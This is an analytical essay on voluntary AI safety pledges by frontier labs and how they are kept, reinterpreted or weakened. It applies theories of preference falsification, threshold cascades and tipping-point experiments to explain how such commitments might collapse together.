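# Corporate conformity cascades and the fragility of voluntary AI safety commitments

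## What AI companies have promised, and what makes a promise voluntary

Companies in one industry often make the same public promise at about the same time. Banks have done so with climate targets, large employers with diversity programmes, and developers of artificial intelligence with safety. Companies sometimes also abandon a shared promise together, within months. The reasons matter for AI because most of the early rules for the most capable systems were promises that the developers wrote themselves.

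The companies concerned are mainly frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which develop the most capable general AI models. They compete closely, so a lab that holds back a model to make it safer risks falling behind the others. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires and that the company can withdraw on its own. The labs have made pledges to the US government, at an international summit in Seoul, and in their own published policies.

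### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. The last two, broader commitments were to research harms to society and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

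Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so both sides understood them as a stopgap. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

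The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed them at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, including Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it which risks it would treat as intolerable. The strongest commitment in the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the stated level. The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public.

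Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By late 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the twenty as having failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

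### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

A safety framework is a lab's published policy naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the lab will have in place when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Seoul summit asked for one. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then in existence and found that nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight included conditions for halting its development.

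At the core of the stronger frameworks is what Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. His primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if that is what it takes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, had such a rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It worked like this:

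1. Anthropic named the capability: significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. It tested a model in full if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training computation that also counts gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.
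3. If the tests could not show that the model was well short of the named capability, Anthropic had to act as though the model had it.
4. The model then needed protections that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security good enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic also had to check that the model did not call for something stronger still.
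5. Without those safeguards, Anthropic was not to deploy the model.

The third step is the most demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the company. The fifth is less strict than it looks, because a lab that could not install the safeguards at once could use interim measures if it judged that they reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Karnofsky defends rules of this kind by arguing that people who disagree about AI can still agree on them. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. This helps explain why so many companies adopted frameworks. It also means that companies face much of the burden later, when a model nears the named capability and rivals may be nearing it too.

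In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%, so higher scores were possible. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the bar is high for a young field, and they graded documents rather than conduct. Still, many of the promises to pause are qualified by phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave an outsider with little to check.

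### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting a promise

Under a voluntary framework, the company writes the rules, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the text. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to frameworks, though companies still choose much of what goes into them. Otherwise, concern for its reputation is what holds a company to its pledge. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original approach relied on companies finding it embarrassing to miss a standard they had themselves tied to safety, and never needed ironclad promises.

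Embarrassment works only if people can see the failure, and some failures are much easier to see than others. A company can break its promise by not doing what the text requires, reinterpret the text so that it doesn't cover the awkward case, or revise the promise so that the company's conduct no longer violates it.

Breaches are easiest to identify when a commitment includes a date or a number. Eight of the Seoul signatories missed their deadline outright. xAI published a draft on time, but it consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on monitoring by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The fuller version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model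 that had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher classes this as ignoring the rules, which seems right, but xAI said the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. A company can turn almost any breach into a dispute about interpretation if it gets to decide what its commitments mean.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is a clearer example of reinterpretation. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to call for safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the passage. No independent body existed to settle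 the disagreement before the release.

Revising a promise leaves the least to object to, because the company then complies with the new version. Stelling and colleagues found that when xAI replaced its February 2025 draft that August, it changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of safeguards. Google DeepMind's third version replaced a numerical benchmark, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave clear reasons. The Seoul text permits revision only with a public explanation, so a silent weakening is itself a kind of breach. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did explain its decision at length.

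Some revisions strengthen a company's commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, and one of the 2026 updates gave an oversight trust a say in choosing outside reviewers. Different kinds of failure can also occur together. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It blamed this partly on an ambiguous definition of the interval, which it lengthened to six months. The lapse was trivial, and the company reported it voluntarily. But the episode combined a missed deadline, unclear wording and a looser rule, and someone who read only the new text would have seen nothing wrong.

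### How far companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check on the early promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only material that a company had itself published by the end of 2024 as evidence.

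The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. The first group's two-month head start can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The White House had asked essentially the same of every company, although several of the later signatories do little model development of their own.

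Labelling of AI-made sound and images was the best-kept commitment, with an average score of 92.2%, though half the companies made no such models and passed by default. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. Security of model weights scored lowest, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. One company's score would account for the difference, since the detailed table gives Palantir full marks but the text reports that no company earned them. On either figure, most of the signatories had published nothing that counted. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

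A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. It doesn't prove a breach, since a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. The method could also be generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could verify, which was about half after more than a year.

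### Promises that depend on other companies' promises

If later signatories joined partly because the leaders had, they may have had less reason of their own to stay. The scores are consistent with this idea but do not establish it, because the study did not examine motives. The frameworks provide better evidence of dependence, since some labs define their duties by reference to their rivals. Google DeepMind assesses dangerous capabilities relative to models that are already "widely available", and Meta's critical level applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too. Anthropic made the dependence explicit in 2026, when it argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Williams and Freund, who report this argument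 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will now treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company defects when it breaks, weakens or leaves a shared commitment that others still keep. The thesis to be tested is that when a pledge depends on each company expecting the others to keep it, defection by a few powerful companies can make the pledge collapse, even among companies that would have stayed if the powerful ones had. The rival possibility is that the other companies were going to leave anyway, because a change of government affected them all at once or because the promise had never constrained them much.

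## Preference falsification: saying in public what one does not want in private

A company that drops a pledge soon after a powerful rival does may never have wanted the pledge. The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of such hidden reluctance, though he wrote about citizens and governments rather than companies. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definitions from his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", and a public preference is what the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

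Kuran first modelled the idea in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), where pressure groups compete for support and people vote openly. He found that a policy few people want in private can still win strong public support, but not if the ballot is secret.

### The point at which someone switches sides

In Kuran's book, three kinds of utility affect which position a person takes in public. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) illustrates them on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose someone's ideal policy is at 30. Getting that policy would bring intrinsic utility, which is the value of the outcome itself. Saying "30" brings expressive utility, which is the satisfaction of speaking honestly. Saying "70" brings reputational utility if that is the answer other people respond to best.

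Kuran applied the idea to revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). There he leaves out the value of the outcome, because one citizen's stated opinion has almost no effect on who governs. That leaves reputation and integrity (his earlier name for the value of self-expression). Let x be how much a person privately wants change, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Let S be the share of people, weighted by their influence, whom the person expects to back the opposition. The payoffs are then:

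- for backing the government, f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- for backing the opposition, F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational reward from each side, which grows with that side's support. N gives the reward for integrity, which grows as the public position gets closer to the private one. The person switches to the opposition when the second payoff exceeds the first, which is when

F(S) − f(1 − S) > N(1 − x) − N(x).

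The left side is the reputational advantage of joining the opposition, and the right side is the integrity a person would lose by joining. This loss is negative for anyone who privately leans towards change.

As an invented example, suppose the reputational reward for supporting either side starts from the same base and rises by one unit as that side's support goes from nobody to everybody, and complete honesty is worth half a unit more than complete falsification. The switching point is then S = ½ + ½(½ − x). Someone who strongly wants change (x = 0.8) joins the opposition once its expected support passes 35%. Someone who mostly likes the government (x = 0.2) holds out until 65%, then joins a movement they privately dislike. Each person who switches raises S for everyone else, which can start a chain of exits.

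### Why reversals surprise even the people who take part

Kuran compares two imaginary societies with the same private discontent, in which everyone publicly backs the government. In the first, a mass movement could sustain itself only if people expected the opposition to have more than 50% support. In the second, the opposition can reward its supporters better, so an expectation of just over 20% would be enough, and the movement would go on to win over everybody. Counting public supporters would not reveal this difference.

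A rise in private discontent may also stay hidden. In another of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population wants complete change, but nobody speaks up because the penalty for going first is too great. People know their own preferences and perhaps those of their families and close friends. To learn what others want, they would have to run a poll, which costs money and mostly benefits other people. So the discontented mislead one another as well as the government, and a minor event can set off a large reversal.

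The Iranian revolution is his main example. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the movement from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December his aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after April, when his permission to stay in France would expire. The Shah left Iran in January 1979.

Afterwards the revolution seemed inevitable. Kuran attributes this partly to a habit of assuming that great events have great causes, and partly to the people involved, who now had reason to exaggerate how early they had turned against the old regime. This incentive to exaggerate also matters when studying companies. In *Preference Falsification* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes recent conversations in which people said they had never liked diversity programmes but "couldn't say so until now". Many of them may have been telling the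 truth. But by March 2025 political pressure in America had turned against such programmes, so someone who had sincerely supported them also had a reason to say this. Statements made before the reversal, or in confidence, are better evidence of what people believed.

### Lies, changes of mind and silence

Preference falsification is narrower than dishonesty because it means misrepresenting what one wants. A company that dislikes a safety pledge but signs it because officials and its own staff expect it to is falsifying its preferences. A car dealer who hides a fault to make money is lying about the car, but his motive is plain. The distinction is less clear when a company signs mainly to attract customers, which is closer to advertising, though the company is still seeking approval.

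After a sincere change of mind, people say the same thing in public as they do in confidence. To an outsider, this change can look just like the end of falsification, since in both cases someone drops an old position and adopts a new one. Social pressure can also change what people privately want. In his New Republic review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Sunstein explains Kuran's view that people who hold an unpopular belief may eventually give it up because holding it is distressing. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out this effect and treats private preferences as given.

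People who stay tactfully silent withhold a preference without inventing another. A guest who says nothing about politics at dinner is silent, while one who applauds a speech he hates is falsifying his preference. Similarly, a company that stops mentioning its climate target tells the public less than one that signs a target it opposes. The 1989 model does not include silence as an option, which is a limitation because companies can often say nothing.

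### How researchers measure hidden preferences

The simplest method is to ask people anonymously and compare the answers with what they say under their own names. But respondents may not trust that their answers are anonymous. A list experiment gives them more protection. Researchers divide respondents at random and show one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view on any one statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs many more respondents.

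Researchers can also ask people what they think others believe. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott did this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), a study of 500 young married men in Riyadh. At the time, Saudi custom let husbands decide whether their wives worked. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in the room would agree. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure and offered all of them a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Some months later, about 16% of the wives of the men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

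This is strong evidence for the part of Kuran's theory about mistaken beliefs. The researchers randomly chose which men received the correction, and behaviour changed even though the only thing the men had learned about women's work was what their neighbours thought of it. It is weaker evidence of falsification, since men who supported women working may have kept quiet rather than said they opposed it.

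A figure reported by Econlib deserves more caution. In confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. A reader replied that the researchers clearly had their own view on the matter, and that students who tailor their opinions for professors might do the same for interviewers. The interviewers also asked whether students had *ever* pretended, so one insincere remark in several years would count.

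None of these methods is easy to use with the heads of AI companies. There are too few leaders for a list experiment, and even an anonymous survey might reveal who gave which answer. Surveying staff is more practical, and an open letter that accepts anonymous signatures offers some of the same protection as an anonymous survey. The best evidence about the leaders themselves will probably be private messages that later become public, or what they do when the pressure on them changes.

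### Whether a company can have a private preference

Kuran wrote about individuals, and a company has no mind in which to conceal a wish. It may still have something close to a private preference. The argument runs as follows:

1. Executives, staff and investors each have views about what the company should do, and would state them in a secret ballot.
2. The company has ways of turning those views into a decision, such as a vote of the board. These would lead to some policy even if outsiders neither rewarded nor punished the company for announcing it.
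3. Outsiders do reward and punish companies. Governments award contracts, customers can leave, and skilled engineers choose where to work. The company therefore announces a policy that the coalition running it can afford to state.
4. If that policy differs from the one in step 2 because of the outside pressure, the company has falsified its preference.

A sceptic would object to the second step because firms have only incentives. On this view, the reactions of customers and officials create a firm's preferences rather than distort them, so without those reactions the firm would have no preferred policy to hide.

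Kuran's article discusses an actor much like this. The economist Gordon Tullock had earlier explained revolutions in terms of people who lose nothing by being insincere and join the winning side as soon as it benefits them. If honesty has no value in the numerical example above, every switching point moves to 50%. Companies that place no value on honesty could all abandon a pledge in the same week, even if none of them had hidden anything.

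Kuran pointed out, against Tullock, that the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. Similarly, if firms with nearly the same incentives leave a pledge at different times, or one refuses to leave when staying is costly, the convictions of the people inside probably matter. A founder who controls the votes can put principle ahead of profit, and employees can threaten to resign. This is hard to test, though, because no two firms have identical incentives, and a holdout may simply have different customers.

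The sceptic is right that a firm's motives are hard to separate from outside pressure. The theory is easier to defend as a claim about the people who run the firm, who can say things they do not believe. A company's private preference then means what its decision-makers would choose if they did not have to worry about the reaction. If they disagree deeply, there may be no such preference. Kuran made a related point about political parties, which need some agreement among their leaders before they can change course. A company can likewise keep repeating an old position because its leaders have not agreed on a new one.

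Kuran's account is also harder to apply to frontier labs because there are only a handful of them. He could ignore the value of the outcome because one citizen hardly affects it. Rasmusen notes that in small groups people know their statements may decide the result, so they may exaggerate or conceal their views to get their way. The head of a lab might call for a slowdown to bring one about, or sound eager to race to discourage a rival. Either statement could be insincere without being a response to social pressure.

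### Hidden indifference and hidden caution at the labs

Under Kuran's formula, either side could be hiding its real preferences. A lab leader who cares little about safety has reason to sign a pledge when a government and the public reward concern about AI, and a leader who would like to slow down has reason to keep quiet about it when they reward speed. If both signed in 2023 and weakened their promises two years later, their public records would look the same. Their conduct might still differ, because the indifferent leader would probably cut safety work once nobody demanded it, while the cautious one might continue it but stop talking about it.

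People can also hold both preferences sincerely. Kuran treats private preferences as the true ones, but Sunstein objects that what people say in public sometimes expresses what they think is right after reflection, and that their private wishes may embarrass them. An executive who wants to beat a competitor may sincerely believe that the whole industry should slow down.

In late 2024, some commentators expected hidden indifference or hostility to AI safety to surface. Soon after the US presidential election, From the New World's *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns* announced that "the preference cascade is coming for 'AI Safety'". The newsletter, which opposes AI safety legislation, compared this to reversals of opinion about Covid lockdowns and diversity programmes. Its main evidence was that, after a Bloomberg article, people worried about AI had begun to concede that making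 models larger was bringing diminishing returns. That would be a change of belief in response to news, which does not show that anyone had been hiding a preference. AI models have also kept improving quickly since then.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Kuran's ideas for a different purpose at about the same time. According to *Preference Falsification and Cascade*, an anonymous blog post from December 2024, he spoke of experiencing a significant preference cascade. The post connects the remark with people's new willingness to support Donald Trump in public. Turpentine's page for a podcast interview with him, *Ending Woke, Why Elon Wins, and a Return to Innovation*, lists preference falsification as a topic alongside diversity programmes and private group chats, and links to Kuran's book. Neither page relates these ideas to AI safety.

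Andreessen's story fits the theory only in part. He did see a reputational risk in celebrating Trump's win, which Fortune (2024) reported he feared would get him written off as a "crazy right-winger." But he had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016, and in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he described being shocked by Trump's first victory and spending six years rebuilding his view of the world. That sounds mostly like a sincere change of mind. He had also been open about his views on AI. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* recounts that he published a manifesto for faster AI development in October 2023, when concern about safety was near its political height.

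Some people working on AI also seem to have hidden their caution. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, as saying that many people at other organisations agreed with it but gave a "watered-down version" in public. The institute has an interest in believing this, and its remark does not show what the heads of the labs thought. The pressure to sound unworried is better documented. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, from an investor's newsletter, described technology companies hurrying to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return became more likely. It said this was "not the time to appear opposed to faster American technological progress".

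## Threshold cascades, and why the exit of a large company matters more

In Kuran's formula, each person has a point at which they change sides, and the number who end up changing depends on how those points are spread across the group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out how to calculate this number in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. For a pledge, a company's threshold is the share of other companies that must leave before it does.

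A threshold combines a company's reasons for and against leaving a pledge without showing what they are. One company may want to leave but fear being criticized alone. Another may value the pledge but be unable to compete while keeping it once its rivals have left. Both could have a threshold of 40%, so a chain of exits can happen without any preference falsification. A company can also leave without changing its mind, because in Granovetter's account people's thresholds are already set and only the number of others who have acted changes.

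### From thresholds to an outcome

The calculation has four steps:

1. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower.
2. Let r(t) be the share who have acted by round t.
3. In the next round, everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) acts, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).
4. Repeat this until the share stops changing. The group has then reached a resting point, where F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with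 one person. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Less artificial crowds behave in much the same way. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, hardly anyone riots. As their standard deviation (a measure of spread) grows, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

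*Modelling social norms* notes that a group can also have more than one stable level of participation. Under Granovetter's rule, when the thresholds have a standard deviation of 10, the crowd settles at about one rioter. But if an outside event brought 15 people into the riot at once, the riot would grow to nearly 100. A pledge could likewise go years with almost no exits and still collapse after one large shock.

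Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who act partly at random, so that they might join slightly too early or hold back slightly too long. This randomness made large groups more predictable, because somebody usually filled any gap in the chain. Groups of 1,000 all reached full participation within about ten rounds. Groups of ten remained erratic. After 100 rounds, the share taking part still had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across groups, compared with 27 when nobody acted at random. There are fewer than ten leading frontier labs, so each lab's threshold matters, and their average attitude to a pledge is a poor guide to whether it will last.

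### Six labs of different sizes

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd is equally influential, but he also showed how to relax this assumption. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting stays out. But if he is friends with 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he gives each friend double weight, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

For companies, the threshold can be a share of the market. In this invented example, six labs have signed a pledge, and each will leave once the labs that have already left hold a certain market share.

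| Lab | Market share (%) | Leaves once this share has gone (%) | Share gone after its exit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| A | 30 | 70 | 100 |

F leaves unprompted. Its 5% is enough to make D leave, and D's exit brings the total to 15%, which is enough for E. Each exit brings the total exactly to the next lab's threshold, until A, the most committed of the six, leaves too.

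If E's threshold were 20 instead of 15, the chain would stop at 15%. Four labs with 85% of the market would keep the pledge, and an observer might reasonably call the pledge robust.

If A now leaves for reasons of its own, such as a new owner or a dispute with the government, the total jumps from 15% to 45%. That is well above E's and C's thresholds and equal to B's, so all three leave in the next round, though none is less committed than it was when the pledge looked safe. A's exit would trigger no others only if B, C and E all had thresholds above 45%. If only some of them did, the cascade would restart but might stop before everyone had left. With E's threshold at 20% and B's and C's at 60%, it would stop at 55%.

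Whether an exit starts a cascade depends on the other labs' thresholds as well as the size of the lab that leaves. If E, rather than A, had left for its own reasons, the total would have reached 25%, which is C's threshold, and everyone would still have left. But a large lab's exit can trigger others even when their thresholds are higher. If C's threshold were 30%, E's exit would no longer cause anyone else to leave, while A's would still end the whole pledge.

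In this example, A's staying would affect the others less than its leaving. If A had refused to leave in the original chain, the other five would have left anyway, because none of them needed to see more than 45% of the market leave. Through its market share alone, a large company that stays can retain only those companies that would stay with it even if all the rest left.

Market share is also a rough measure of influence. A lab with modest sales but a strong reputation for caution might have more influence than other labs with similar revenue, especially on a safety pledge.

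### What rivals infer when a large company leaves

When a large company leaves, the others may also wonder what it knows. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004), a paper on currency crises, separates this effect from the effect of size. The title refers to the financier George Soros.

In their model, a central bank holds its currency at a fixed exchange rate, and traders decide whether to bet against it. The bank gives up the fixed rate if the share of traders' money bet against the currency is at least θ, which represents the strength of the economy. Betting against the currency costs a trader t and pays 1 if the bank gives up. Nobody knows θ exactly, but every trader has a private estimate. One large trader controls a share λ of the money, and countless small traders control the rest.

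If all traders are small and estimates are very accurate, the fixed rate collapses whenever θ is below 1 − t. When t is 0.4, for example, it collapses at any strength below 0.60. The table shows the corresponding figures when one trader controls 30% of the money.

| The large trader is | Others cannot see its move | Others see its move first |
|---|---|---|
| far better informed than the rest | 0.72 | 1 if it attacks, 0 if it holds back |
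| far worse informed than the rest | 0.60 | 0.72 if it attacks, 0.42 if it holds back |

At this size, a trader whose moves the small traders can't see makes no difference if it is badly informed, but a well-informed one makes them bolder, so a somewhat stronger economy can now succumb.

Visibility matters much more. When the small traders can see a large trader's move, they no longer have to guess what 30% of the money is doing, even if that trader is badly informed. When the large trader is also far better informed than they are, they disregard their own estimates and copy it. If it attacks, the fixed rate falls whenever an attack could succeed, and if it holds back, the rate survives unless the economy is too weak to sustain it anyway. In that case, the trader's share of the money drops out of the formula, and its size matters only because it makes the trader visible and gives it a reason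 to signal.

For a pledge, θ would be the share of the industry that has to leave before outsiders stop expecting companies to keep it, and t would be the penalty for leaving, chiefly damage to a company's reputation. A large lab's exit should then harm the pledge most when the lab leaves openly and its rivals believe it knows something they don't, such as how officials will react. If rivals attribute the exit to the lab's own troubles, it should affect them mainly through the lab's share of the industry, which counts toward θ.

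The two models also predict different orders of exit. In the six-lab example, the smallest lab leaves first. In the currency model, the small traders wait because they lose nothing by waiting and can watch what the large trader does. The large trader moves early to influence them. So if the minor signatories of a pledge stay until the leader leaves and then leave together, that fits the currency model better than a chain of small steps.

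The result may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, the small traders in the model, like Kuran's citizens, ignore how their own moves affect everyone else, which labs in an industry of six would not do. Second, the model assumes that the large trader profits from a collapse. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large investor with substantial holdings in the country might prefer the currency to survive, and its presence would then make an attack less likely. A leading lab that has already paid for expensive safeguards might want its rivals to stay bound by the same promise. But such an investor would still join an attack that it thought likely enough to succeed, and a lab might likewise abandon the promise if it thought the commitment was likely enough to collapse.

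### Common knowledge

Unlike private doubts, an open exit also becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose all six labs privately think a pledge is finished, and each has heard similar doubts from one or two others. F may still not know whether C knows about B's doubts, so it can't tell whether C expects B to leave. But if A renounces the pledge at a press conference, every lab knows about it and knows that the others know.

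The currency model depends on the traders not having common knowledge of θ. If they all knew θ exactly, and knew that the others did too, then either outcome would be possible in a middling economy, because they would all attack if they expected an attack and none would if they didn't. Private estimates, however accurate, remove this ambiguity because a trader in Corsetti and colleagues' model can't be sure that the others know what he knows. He has to use his own estimate to judge how they will act. When the large trader visibly moves first, the others can all coordinate on that move.

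Granovetter noticed a related problem, which the sociologist Robert Merton called pluralistic ignorance. If people act in secret, others can't count them, so the number acting may pass many members' thresholds without anyone noticing. Granovetter's example is villagers who adopt family planning but keep quiet about it. Similarly, a company that silently stops keeping a pledge adds little to the number of defections its rivals perceive. The pledge may therefore appear intact for some time after several members have stopped acting on it, and one public exit could then reveal how weak it has become.

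### What happens in the laboratory

The models assume that people respond to one another in this way. Experiments can test this assumption directly because researchers can set how many people push for change and how large the penalty is for differing from the group.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of confederates who always used the same alternative.

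In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and they failed every time. On average, 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the ordinary participants in each group switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

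This is good evidence that a tipping point can exist, but the 25% figure is specific to this game. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal, and in their model it rises when people remember more past rounds. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name over the other, and every confederate had the same influence. The result therefore doesn't show that a lab with 30% of the market could overturn any pledge by leaving.

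*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested norm change with real stakes. Its 1,020 participants were divided into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, everyone chose blue or green and met a random partner. Blue paid everyone more at first, so it became the norm. Payments then changed for one person after another until everyone would have been better off with green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was largest for those who broke with the majority first.

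Andreoni and colleagues calculated the point at which switching pays even for someone who doubts that their own example will speed things up. If b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, that point is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

A large penalty raises the tipping point towards half the group, and a large gain lowers it. When Andreoni and colleagues set the tipping point at 43%, none of six societies abandoned blue, although blue had become worse for everyone. At 30% all six switched, and at 23% five of six did. In six further societies the participants chose the penalty themselves and set it too high. Their tipping point averaged about 40%, and five of the six kept blue. The model correctly predicted 23 of these 24 outcomes. The chance of change falls sharply when the tipping point is above 35%.

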